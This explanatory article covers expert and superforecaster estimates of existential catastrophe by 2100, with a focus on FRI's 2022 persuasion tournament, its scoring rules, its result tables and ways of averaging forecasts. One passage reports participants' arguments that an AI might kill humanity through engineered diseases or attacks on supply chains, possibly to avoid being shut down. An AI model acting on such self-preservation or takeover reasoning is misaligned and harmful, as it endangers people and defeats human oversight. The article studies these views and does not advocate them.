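# The Probability of Existential Catastrophe by 2100: Why Forecasters' Estimates Differ and How Conditional Forecasts Report Changes of Belief

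## What does a probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 measure?

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The causes that researchers discuss most include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence outside human control. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so researchers can't estimate the probability from past cases and have usually asked people for their judgement instead. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction, has asked both specialists and generalists with good forecasting records. Their estimates for 2100 range from under one in a thousand to over one in ten, and changed little after long discussion. Interpreting these estimates requires knowing what a figure like "3% by 2100" measures.

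### A stated degree of belief

The chance that an American dies of a lightning strike is on the order of one in 300,000, a frequency calculated from recorded deaths. Ezra Karger, an economist and a research director at FRI, used this figure in a demonstration in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, first guessed that a person's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger gave her the lightning figure, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, which was much closer to the true rate of around one in 50,000. Both of her answers were *subjective probabilities*, numbers that express how strongly a person believes something, and both could be checked against a known rate. Extinction through AI has no such rate. Karger hopes to narrow the gap between the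 two kinds of question by studying intermediate ones, such as how likely lightning will be to kill a random person fifty years from now, but he admits that the leap from cases with a base rate (a frequency in past data) to cases without one is hard to understand.

Philosophers and economists often explain such numbers through betting. Someone who gives an event a 5% probability should regard five cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. Under the laws of probability, nobody can consistently think extinction by 2050 is more likely than extinction by 2100, because the longer period includes the shorter. People do break such rules. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) give the example of a forecaster who rates a war within three years as less likely than a war in any single one of those years. But one forecaster can estimate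 0.1% and another 25% without either being inconsistent, and the laws of probability give no reason to prefer either estimate.

To *elicit* a probability is to ask a person a precisely worded question, with a deadline, and record the number they give. Some published figures are instead derived from an argument. *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) derives a catastrophic risk of 0.2% a year, or about 18% over a century, from a version of the Doomsday Argument. The argument starts from the premise that we have no particular reason to think we were born especially early or late among all the humans who will ever live. From this premise and a rough count of births so far, one can estimate how many births are still to come. Disputing the result requires finding fault with a premise or a step in the derivation. A person who writes "18%" on a questionnaire may have excellent reasons for it, but they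 have not deduced the number from those reasons.

A forecaster can break the question into parts and calculate an answer, but the probabilities given to the parts are still degrees of belief. Rose Hadshar, in a post she wrote with FRI, reproduces an example from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith gave 65% to the claim that by 2070 people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan and act strategically, and 80% to there being strong incentives to deploy them. He gave 40% to the claim that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive anyway. He gave 65% to some deployed systems seeking power on a scale that causes, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier claims hold, so multiplying them gives the probability that all four are true, about 14%.

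### Estimates before the tournaments

People published such estimates long before anyone collected them systematically. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the best guesses of participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. They rated molecular nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI the most likely causes, at 5% each. The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating its results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people who travel to a conference on global catastrophe are not a random sample of informed opinion. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He attributed most of that risk to AI, at one in ten,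 and put the risk from engineered pandemics at about one in thirty. Ord meant these figures to convey orders of magnitude, and they already allow for his expectation that humanity will come to take the risks more seriously.

Ord's widely cited table contains one man's forecasts, as Karger pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris, and no single author can know nuclear strategy, virology and machine learning equally well. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock looked for a systematic survey that had asked a large group about all these risks together, found none, and in 2021 applied for a grant to run one.

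### What has to happen

Their team spent about six months on definitions. Karger said that in earlier writing on AI, a "risk" could be anything from people finding the technology annoying to everyone dying, and forecasters who have different events in mind cannot properly disagree. The 2022 tournament that followed used two thresholds, one for extinction and one for global catastrophe. A year later, FRI brought together people who disagreed sharply about AI. For that project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined existential catastrophe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Ord's concept of existential catastrophe is broader than any of these definitions.

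| Outcome | Who uses it | What has to happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | FRI's 2022 tournament | The world population falls below 5,000 | 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| Global catastrophe | FRI's 2022 tournament | At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| Existential catastrophe | Rosenberg and colleagues | Humanity goes extinct; or world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) for at least a million years; or the population stays below 1 million for at least a million years | Extinction or the start of the collapse before 2100 |
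| Existential catastrophe, wide sense | Ord | Humanity loses its long-term potential | 2120 |

A global catastrophe on this scale means some 800 million deaths. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify. Yet it is far short of extinction, since as many as nine in ten people may survive. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 9% probability to a global catastrophe by 2100 from any cause and 1% to extinction. Even so, careful people use the terms loosely. Karger, in the same interview, called both outcomes types of "existential catastrophe".

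The economic threshold in the 2023 definition is about a hundredth of present world output, and the million years approximate "never recovers". FRI's Josh Rosenberg wrote in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the organisers had considered various definitions and obtained the agreement of some key people on the worried side. Although the wording is precise, an observer in 2100 could know that civilisation had collapsed in 2090 and still not know whether the collapse counted as an existential catastrophe, because the answer would depend on the next million years. A forecaster therefore has to judge both how likely a collapse is and how likely survivors are to rebuild.

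The definitions also don't fit neatly inside one another. Suppose a plague leaves 4,000 people alive, and their descendants repopulate the earth. That would count as extinction under the tournament's rules, but it would not count at all under the 2023 definition or Ord's. Hadshar calls Ord's definition strictly broader than the tournament's, which is right except in cases like this one. Conversely, a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might destroy humanity's potential without any extra deaths. Ord's definition includes such a future, as does the one in Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk*, which covers any permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development.

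The threshold matters more for some causes than for others. The 2008 survey asked about several death tolls, and for natural pandemics the medians fell from 60% for a million deaths to 5% for a billion and 0.05% for extinction. For superintelligent AI they were 10%, 5% and 5%. As a group, the respondents seem to have thought that an AI that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone, but that a pandemic would end before it did. Someone who shares that view of AI will give similar numbers under several definitions, while the numbers of someone who thinks an AI disaster would probably leave survivors, as a pandemic would, will depend on the definition. Comparing these two people's estimates can be badly misleading if they used different definitions.

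### Whose belief, and how to write it down

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of participant. *Superforecasters* are generalists whom Tetlock's earlier research identified by their unusually accurate answers, over a year or two, to questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. *Domain experts* work professionally on a particular danger, at universities, companies or think tanks. The experts in FRI's tournament were volunteers, and Karger warns against treating their answers as representative of experts in general. The experts know their subject, but few have a tested record of prediction. The superforecasters earned their record on short-run questions, and most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

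Reports usually give a group's median. If five people answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 50%, the median is 0.5%, while the mean is about 10.5%, nearly all of it from the 50% answer. Because a single extreme answer has little effect on the median, a reader who sees only the median can't tell that one person answered 50%.

U stands for the *ultimate question*, the long-run outcome that everyone cares about. In the 2023 project, U was "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?" P(U) is a forecaster's *baseline estimate* of its probability, all things considered. An *intermediate question*, c, bears on U and resolves sooner. P(U|c), read "the probability of U given c", is the forecaster's estimate of U assuming c turns out a particular way. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who starts from P(U) = 25% and sees a one-in-five chance that some event happens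 by 2030. If it does, her estimate falls to 6.2%; if it does not, it rises to 29.7%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these estimates must average to 25%, because her baseline already includes her uncertainty about the event (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%).

### Why nobody can pay for the right answer

Talk is cheap, and a forecaster might exaggerate or simply not try very hard. For short-run questions tournament organisers have a good remedy, the *proper scoring rule*. This is a formula for marking forecasts under which people expect their best mark when they report exactly what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question Karger and colleagues write it as

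2 × (1 − f)²

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever in fact happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Take a forecaster who believes at 70% that a government will fall this year. If she reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Bluffing with 100% raises it to 0.60, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.50. No other report beats 70%. A cruder rule, which paid her merely for being on the right side of 50%, would give her no reason to prefer 70% to 100%.

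The Brier score barely distinguishes between probabilities near zero. Suppose an event occurs that one person had put at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. Their penalties are 1.996 and 2.000, although the first person thought the event a hundred times likelier. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score, ln(f), for existential risks. It gives these two forecasters −6.9 and −11.5, and gives minus infinity to anyone who had declared the event impossible. Karger and colleagues also argue against punishing underestimates of danger more than overestimates. Although underestimating the risk of extinction is clearly the worse mistake, such a rule would lead forecasters to report higher probabilities than they believe, and policymakers can take the stakes into account after they receive the forecasts.

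Forecasts can be scored only once the outcome is known, and for 2100 that is too late to motivate forecasters today. During the 2022 tournament, FRI held money in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-run forecasts. But Karger remarked that nobody will work harder today for ten dollars at the end of the century. At 3% interest, a hundred dollars payable in 2100 was worth only about ten in 2022, and most of the participants will not live to receive it. They also won't be able to learn from their mistakes, which is much of the purpose of scoring forecasts.

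Extinction raises a further difficulty that waiting cannot solve. The economist Robin Hanson observed in Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets* that speculative markets cannot easily forecast the end of the world, because no one is left afterwards to collect. If forecasters can enjoy a reward only in worlds where humanity survives, they earn the most in those worlds by reporting a probability of zero, whatever they believe. A scoring rule that is proper for elections therefore rewards forecasters for understating the risk of extinction. The distortion is milder for a global catastrophe, because most people would still be alive to collect. Hanson proposed a market in tickets to a refuge, which would gain value as disaster approached, while there were still people to trade them.

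Another solution is to pay the pessimist first. Bryan Caplan, an economist who scoffs at AI-driven extinction, described such a bet on Econlib (2017). His opponent, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, received $100 at once and owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists in 2030. Ignoring interest, the deal is attractive to anyone who thinks the probability of the world ending by then is above 50%. With a real interest rate of 2%, the threshold drops to about 35%. Someone who would otherwise have to borrow at more than 5.5% above inflation should take the money even if they have no fear of the world ending. Caplan regarded the bet mainly as a wager on interest rates, and one reader asked how it differed from any other loan. His later wager, in Bet On It's *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, would double his money in under four years, so his opponent is borrowing at something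 like 19% a year or more. Accepting that rate is better evidence of sincere alarm, but it still does not yield a precise probability.

As a substitute, tournament organisers have tried rewarding forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, which can be checked within days. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed this method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. FRI used it in 2022 for its long-run questions, and on that basis Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised. Karger's more exact account is that participants gave their own probability of extinction and separately predicted the answers of superforecasters and experts, and were rewarded only for predicting those answers. The headline figures for 2100 are the participants' own beliefs, and nobody was paid for the accuracy of those.

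## What did the 2022 tournament ask, and what did participants answer?

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran online from June to October 2022. In March of that year, Karger and colleagues had warned that forecasting tournaments are a poor way to get useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies for the long-run outcomes are hard to find. The XPT's designers knew of these problems, so they asked for written reasons as well as numbers, put people with different kinds of knowledge on the same teams, and offered money for good arguments.

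### The participants

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar reverses these figures, but her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* both give 89 superforecasters.

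FRI recruited the superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock's research. They had either earned the title in a 2015 study or finished at the top of the company's later tournaments. To find experts, FRI wrote to organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts independently judged each applicant's publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. According to FRI's full report on the tournament, the 80 experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate. The other 15 study long-run risks to humanity in general.

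The 80 experts ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading laboratories to graduate students. Williams, who counts 14 biorisk experts rather than 12, lists eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two doctors and a professor among them. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. He met only a small fraction of the participants, so his experience is compatible with FRI's description, but at least one team seems to have argued about AI without a machine-learning specialist.

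About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members regard existential risk as the most important problem to work on. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk. This is partly because of where FRI advertised. FRI told a reader of Williams that several of its recruitment channels were close to effective altruism, including a post on the movement's forum. It expected its biorisk experts to be more worried than, say, people who attend the Global Health Security Conference.

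The 3% probability of extinction from AI attributed to "AI experts" is the median forecast of about thirty volunteers, chosen partly for their interest in the question. People who already fear that AI could end the world are more likely to make a career of studying that risk, so the figure is weak evidence of what machine-learning professionals in general believe.

Selection may have worked in the other direction too. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most alarmed experts may have preferred to spend the fifty hours the tournament required on reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told him they didn't think the risks were serious and wouldn't enjoy forecasting them, so those who did sign up may be more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger is not very concerned about bias among the experts, because their answers resemble those in earlier surveys of experts. The resemblance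 is only limited reassurance, since at least one of those surveys, which Sandberg and Bostrom ran in Oxford, drew on much the same sort of people.

### Four stages, and three kinds of payment

Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. They then joined teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from every field, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own once more. Participants couldn't change their answers after 31 October.

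At every stage participants gave reasons for their forecasts, and each team wrote a shared summary of the best arguments for its median and for higher and lower forecasts. Karger puts the total at more than five million words. All discussion was in writing. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant remembered spending about ninety minutes on a single early forecast and then waiting more than a week for a response. He had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous and identified only by username.

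FRI paid bonuses for accurate short-run forecasts and for predicting other participants' answers. It also gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. These prizes rewarded persuasion only indirectly, because a teammate could find an argument useful without changing a forecast.

All participants had to answer the long-run questions about extinction and global catastrophe. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as AI spending or the number of nuclear warheads, and could choose to answer the rest. According to McCluskey, there were 59 questions in total, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found superforecasters and experts about equally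 accurate on 38 near-term questions.

The nuclear question asked for the probability that "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. This wording avoided arguments about whether a terrorist's bomb counted as "nuclear war". The question excluded accidents at power plants, dirty bombs and weapons tests because the experts FRI consulted did not consider them plausible causes of a catastrophe.

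FRI kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried that months of discussion about how a disease might kill everyone might produce *information hazards*, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. The main tournament still covered lesser events, such as a disease killing more than 1% of humanity, an escape from a laboratory or an attack with a biological weapon. Participants answered the withheld questions in two surveys, one before the tournament and one after it, without giving reasons.

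### The medians for 2100

In the table below, "experts" means specialists in that row's field, except in the last row, where it means all the experts together. Extinction means fewer than 5,000 people left, and global catastrophe means at least 10% of humanity dead within five years.

| Cause | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Global catastrophe, experts | Global catastrophe, superforecasters |
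|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.85% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 8% | 4% |
| Asteroids, solar flares and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.0043% | – | 0.05% |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 20% | 9.05% |

The expert columns combine the views of different panels, some of them very small. About 30 AI experts answered the AI questions and 13 nuclear experts answered the nuclear ones, but only seven biorisk experts completed the survey that supplied the figures for pathogens. Williams reports that the experts as a single group rated biological risks below both AI and nuclear weapons, even though the separate panels' figures put extinction from engineered pathogens as more likely than extinction from nuclear weapons.

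The figures for individual causes don't add up to the totals, either. The superforecasters' five figures for extinction sum to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% for extinction from any cause. FRI asked about the total separately, and the total includes dangers that have no row in the table. Medians also need not add up, even when each person's own forecasts do. If three people each give 3% to a different danger and 0% to the rest, the median for every danger is 0%, but the median total is 3%.

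The superforecasters' estimates gave different ratios between some dangers from those Toby Ord had given in *The Precipice* two years earlier. Ord thought AI a hundred times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters thought it about five times as likely to cause extinction. They also reversed his order for the next two dangers, rating nuclear weapons seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, where he had rated engineered pandemics some thirty times as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Hadshar writes that the superforecasters agreed with Ord's ratios but not with the size of his numbers, which is roughly right for nuclear weapons compared with non-human causes but not for these other comparisons.

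### Disagreement about survivors

Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of global catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely the group thinks a catastrophe would be to cause extinction. It is rough because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. For AI, the result is about one in four among the experts and one in six among the superforecasters. For nuclear weapons, it is one in 15 and one in 54, and for engineered pathogens, one in three and one in 80.

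The biorisk experts' and superforecasters' estimates for engineered pathogens differ by a larger factor as the death toll rises. In the main tournament, the experts gave a 10.25% probability to an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 4%. The experts' figure is 2.6 times the superforecasters' at that threshold, nearly four times for the death of 10%, and a hundred times for extinction. Some of this may be noise from a panel of seven.

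It is also hard to reconcile with the experts' other answers. They expected 3.4 attacks with biological weapons that kill over a thousand people by 2050, while the superforecasters expected 2. But for attacks that kill over 100,000, the experts' median forecast was zero and the superforecasters' was about 0.2. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular ways a disaster could happen, or that the experts may have had in mind a way that none of the questions covered, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

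The written arguments about nuclear weapons point to a similar disagreement over survivors. Most forecasters started from a base rate of zero for nuclear catastrophe, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of the bomb, which gives one or two in 77 years. Some of those who started from zero applied the *rule of three*, by which an event that has not happened in n years has, with 95% confidence, a yearly probability below about 3/n. For 77 years, the upper limit is 3.9% a year, which is far too high to help much. Some forecasters counted near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis and guessed how likely each had been to end in war, but they could not be sure what counts as a near miss or how many remain secret.

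Participants' arguments about whether a nuclear war would cause extinction focused on *nuclear winter*, the cooling that might follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sun. Some believed that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Sceptics added that most of the bombs would fall in the Northern Hemisphere and that nobody would target remote Pacific islands. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the experts and superforecasters may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict. Their similar short-run forecasts fit this suggestion, with the experts giving a 4.5% chance and the superforecasters 4% that a nuclear weapon would kill more than a thousand people by 2030, though only four nuclear experts answered that question.

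For natural pathogens, participants could use the historical record. Most teams estimated that diseases killing over 1% of humanity within five years had occurred at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20–24% probability of another by 2100. Experts lowered this figure to about 8% and superforecasters to under 4%, citing vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. The groups started from the same historical estimate but differed by a factor of two on how much medicine has reduced the risk.

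On AI, the teams argued mainly about whether a sufficiently advanced system would exist in time and whether it would have any practical way to kill everyone. The sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. The worried side suggested methods such as engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once. They added that it might have a motive if it expected people to shut it down.

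The groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the experts gave a 25% probability to world output growing by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave it 2% or 3%. Karger thinks that gap is a key part of the disagreement about risk, with both groups expecting impressive machines but the superforecasters expecting society to absorb them gradually and under regulation.

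### How the gap changes with the deadline

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute give these medians for AI and nuclear weapons at all three deadlines:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Global catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
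| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Global catastrophe from nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 1.1 for 2050 and 2.6 for 2100. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' shrinks over the same period, from 200 to 37 to 8. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that whether to use the difference or the ratio depends on what the forecast is for. If someone multiplies the probability by the cost of a disaster to decide how much to spend on preventing it, the two groups' estimates will give answers that differ by the ratio. The difference in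 percentage points matters to someone who wants to keep the risk under a fixed limit, such as 5%.

The very large ratio for 2030 deserves less weight than it seems to, because it compares one in 5,000 with one in a million, and few people have practice telling such small probabilities apart.

The superforecasters also spread the two risks differently over time. Their forecasts imply a 0.05% to 0.07% chance of nuclear catastrophe per year whichever deadline is used, as if the risk were constant. But they place more than 90% of their probability of extinction from AI after 2050, while the AI experts place a little under two-thirds of theirs there. Much of the disagreement about AI risk before 2050 is therefore about how soon AI could become capable of causing extinction. A superforecaster who came to expect powerful AI decades earlier might expect much of the risk to come sooner without raising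 their total estimate very much.

### Worry about one danger and worry about the rest

Participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes these correlations as high. They could be justified, because advanced AI might make engineered diseases easier to create or unsettle the balance between nuclear powers. Someone who is more worried about AI should then be somewhat more worried about pathogens and nuclear weapons too. But the same pattern would appear if people differed in their general outlook, and Karger has suggested that some see the world as fragile and others as resilient.

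The nuclear answers give some support to the idea of a general outlook. Experts from other fields put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, the same as the nuclear experts and twice the superforecasters' figure. Specialists in long-run risk put the probability of nuclear extinction at 0.7%, slightly above the nuclear experts' 0.55%. Greater knowledge of nuclear weapons therefore can't be the only reason the experts were more pessimistic about them than the superforecasters.

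However, general pessimism among the experts doesn't fully explain why the two groups disagreed. Before the tournament, Karger thought the experts might be more worried about every danger, perhaps because they handle small probabilities badly. The forecasts count against this, since the two groups gave almost the same tiny probability of extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes, and the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about catastrophe from natural pathogens. Forecasters can consult a long record of past events for both kinds of danger, but not for AI or engineered diseases.

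FRI reports that experts and superforecasters differed most on AI, in percentage points, and least on nuclear war. Their extinction forecasts for the three man-made dangers in the first table fit this pattern, with gaps of 2.6 points for AI, 1 for engineered pathogens and 0.5 for nuclear weapons. Measured by ratio, the two groups differed by far the most on engineered pathogens, and the ratios for AI and nuclear weapons were nearly equal, at around eight and seven.

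Across the groups, participants who were good at predicting other people's answers, a skill that FRI calls *intersubjective accuracy*, gave lower probabilities of disaster. Hadshar reports that the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth of their group on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. The five AI experts in the top fifth of theirs gave a median of 0.24%, which is lower than the median for all superforecasters. The superforecasters did better than the experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting one another; the two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters belong to a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so the pattern doesn't necessarily show that the best judges are the least worried.

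### How far anyone moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. The clearest movement was on extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% by the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between them roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

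Almost all of the movement in percentage points came from the experts. Karger says the change is statistically significant by a conventional test if the forecasts are treated as independent, but he doesn't put much weight on it. Forecasts made in teams are not independent. The group also had only about thirty people, so a few changes of mind near the middle can shift the median a long way. News may also have contributed, because AI safety was receiving more attention that summer. FRI found some convergence on AI extinction by 2050 and on total extinction, but it had too few early answers to the short-run questions to measure convergence on those.

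The pathogen surveys give a further reason for caution about crediting persuasion, because estimates changed even though the organisers had kept these questions out of the debate. Between the first survey and the second, both groups lowered their estimates of extinction risk from natural pathogens by about a factor of ten. The superforecasters did the same for engineered pathogens, while the experts' estimate rose slightly, so the groups ended further apart on that question than they began. Williams notes that these changes remain when one counts only the people who answered both surveys. Spending months thinking about small probabilities can evidently shift people's estimates tenfold, even if nobody argues about those estimates directly.

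Many participants dropped out before the tournament ended. A commenter on the announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) cites dropout rates of 19% for the superforecasters and 51% for the experts. The final medians for AI include 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so they must include forecasts from people who had already left and could not be persuaded in the last stage. This makes both sides look somewhat more stubborn than they were. But dropout can't be the main reason so few participants changed their minds, because FRI found that few did even among the most active.

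Karger read the exchanges as they happened and saw some participants repeat the same arguments without making progress. An expert would base a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all, and they would repeat the exchange. In other threads, someone pointed out a forgotten fact and the other person revised an estimate. McCluskey's main success was with a participant who found it very mysterious how an AI could ever understand causality. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect, and the problem began to seem solvable. He suspected that the same person had several similar doubts that they never discussed.

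The forecasts closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, which changed how most people thought about AI. In May 2023, after the release of the more capable GPT-4, FRI asked a few of the participants whether they wanted to revise their answers. According to Astral Codex Ten, most did not. On Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, the estimated probability of a global catastrophe from AI rose from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and July 2023.

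## How much of the variation comes from wording, answer format and averaging?

Forecasters within each group in the tournament disagreed with one another far more than the groups' medians did. Some of that disagreement is about the future, but some comes from how people turn a vague belief into a very small number and how researchers combine many numbers into one. Estimates from different studies also vary because the studies asked different questions.

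### The spread inside each group

FRI published the individual answers from the 2022 tournament. The table below pools superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. One answer in twenty lies below the 5th percentile and one in twenty above the 95th. The percentiles and medians exclude answers of exactly zero, which appear in a separate column.

| Cause of extinction | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Answers of exactly zero |
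|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.001% | 2.2% | 49% | 5 of 157 |
| AI | 0.00009% | 1% | 37% | 7 of 163 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 4% | 10 of 161 |
| Asteroids, solar flares and other non-human causes | 0.000015% | 0.005% | 1% | 9 of 159 |

Even without the most extreme tenth of the answers, the estimates for AI range from about one in a million to slightly more than one in three. The higher figure is about 400,000 times the lower. By comparison, the AI experts' median was only eight times the superforecasters'.

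Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the AI question, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave far lower figures. The 15 specialists in long-run risk agreed most closely, though their estimates still varied by a factor of ten to a hundred. They may agree more because they share knowledge, or just because people who choose that profession tend to start from similar views.

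Disagreement measured by ratios seems greatest for the nearest deadline. The AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2030 differ by a factor of around ten billion, much more than their estimates for 2100. The experts don't necessarily disagree more about the next few years, since "very unlikely" may mean one in a thousand to one person and one in a billion to another.

The zeros are hard to interpret for the same reason. Six of the seven people who gave AI no chance of causing extinction were superforecasters. Some may have rounded down a probability they considered negligible. Others may have meant zero literally, and one participant recalled a teammate who believed that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world.

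The confidence intervals that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) printed beside its medians don't show any of this variation. In the comments on FRI's announcement, a reader remarked on how narrow the 95% intervals for total extinction risk were, with the upper end only two to five times the lower. Another reader explained that such an interval shows how far the median might move if FRI had recruited a different set of similar people. Its width depends on how many people answered and how tightly their answers cluster near the middle. Forecasters like round numbers such as 1%, which tightens the cluster, and extreme answers hardly affect the interval, so it can be narrow even when the forecasters hardly agree.

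### Three ways to average

Anyone who wants a single number from such a group has to choose how to combine the answers, and the choice can matter more than which group they ask. Suppose five people put the probability of extinction at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is the middle answer, 1%. The arithmetic mean, the sum divided by five, is 12.2%. The *geometric mean of odds* first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 50% becomes 1 and 10% becomes 0.111. The fifth root of the product of the five odds is 0.0065, and dividing this by one plus itself converts it back into a probability, 0.64%.

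The next table shows how each method responds when one of the five people changes their answer.

| The five answers | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 1% | 12.2% | 0.64% |
| Highest raised from 50% to 90% | 1% | 20.2% | 0.99% |
| Lowest cut from 0.001% to one in a trillion | 1% | 12.2% | 0.026% |
| Lowest cut to zero | 1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Lowest cut to zero, then left out | 5.5% | 15.3% | 3.2% |

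The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the most worried person's estimate and barely on the least worried person's. One can defend it by treating the five people as rival theories, exactly one of which is right, and giving each a one-in-five chance of being right. The laws of probability then require the arithmetic mean. It is also convenient because, if each person's figures for separate causes add up to their total, the averages do too. This is not always true of medians.

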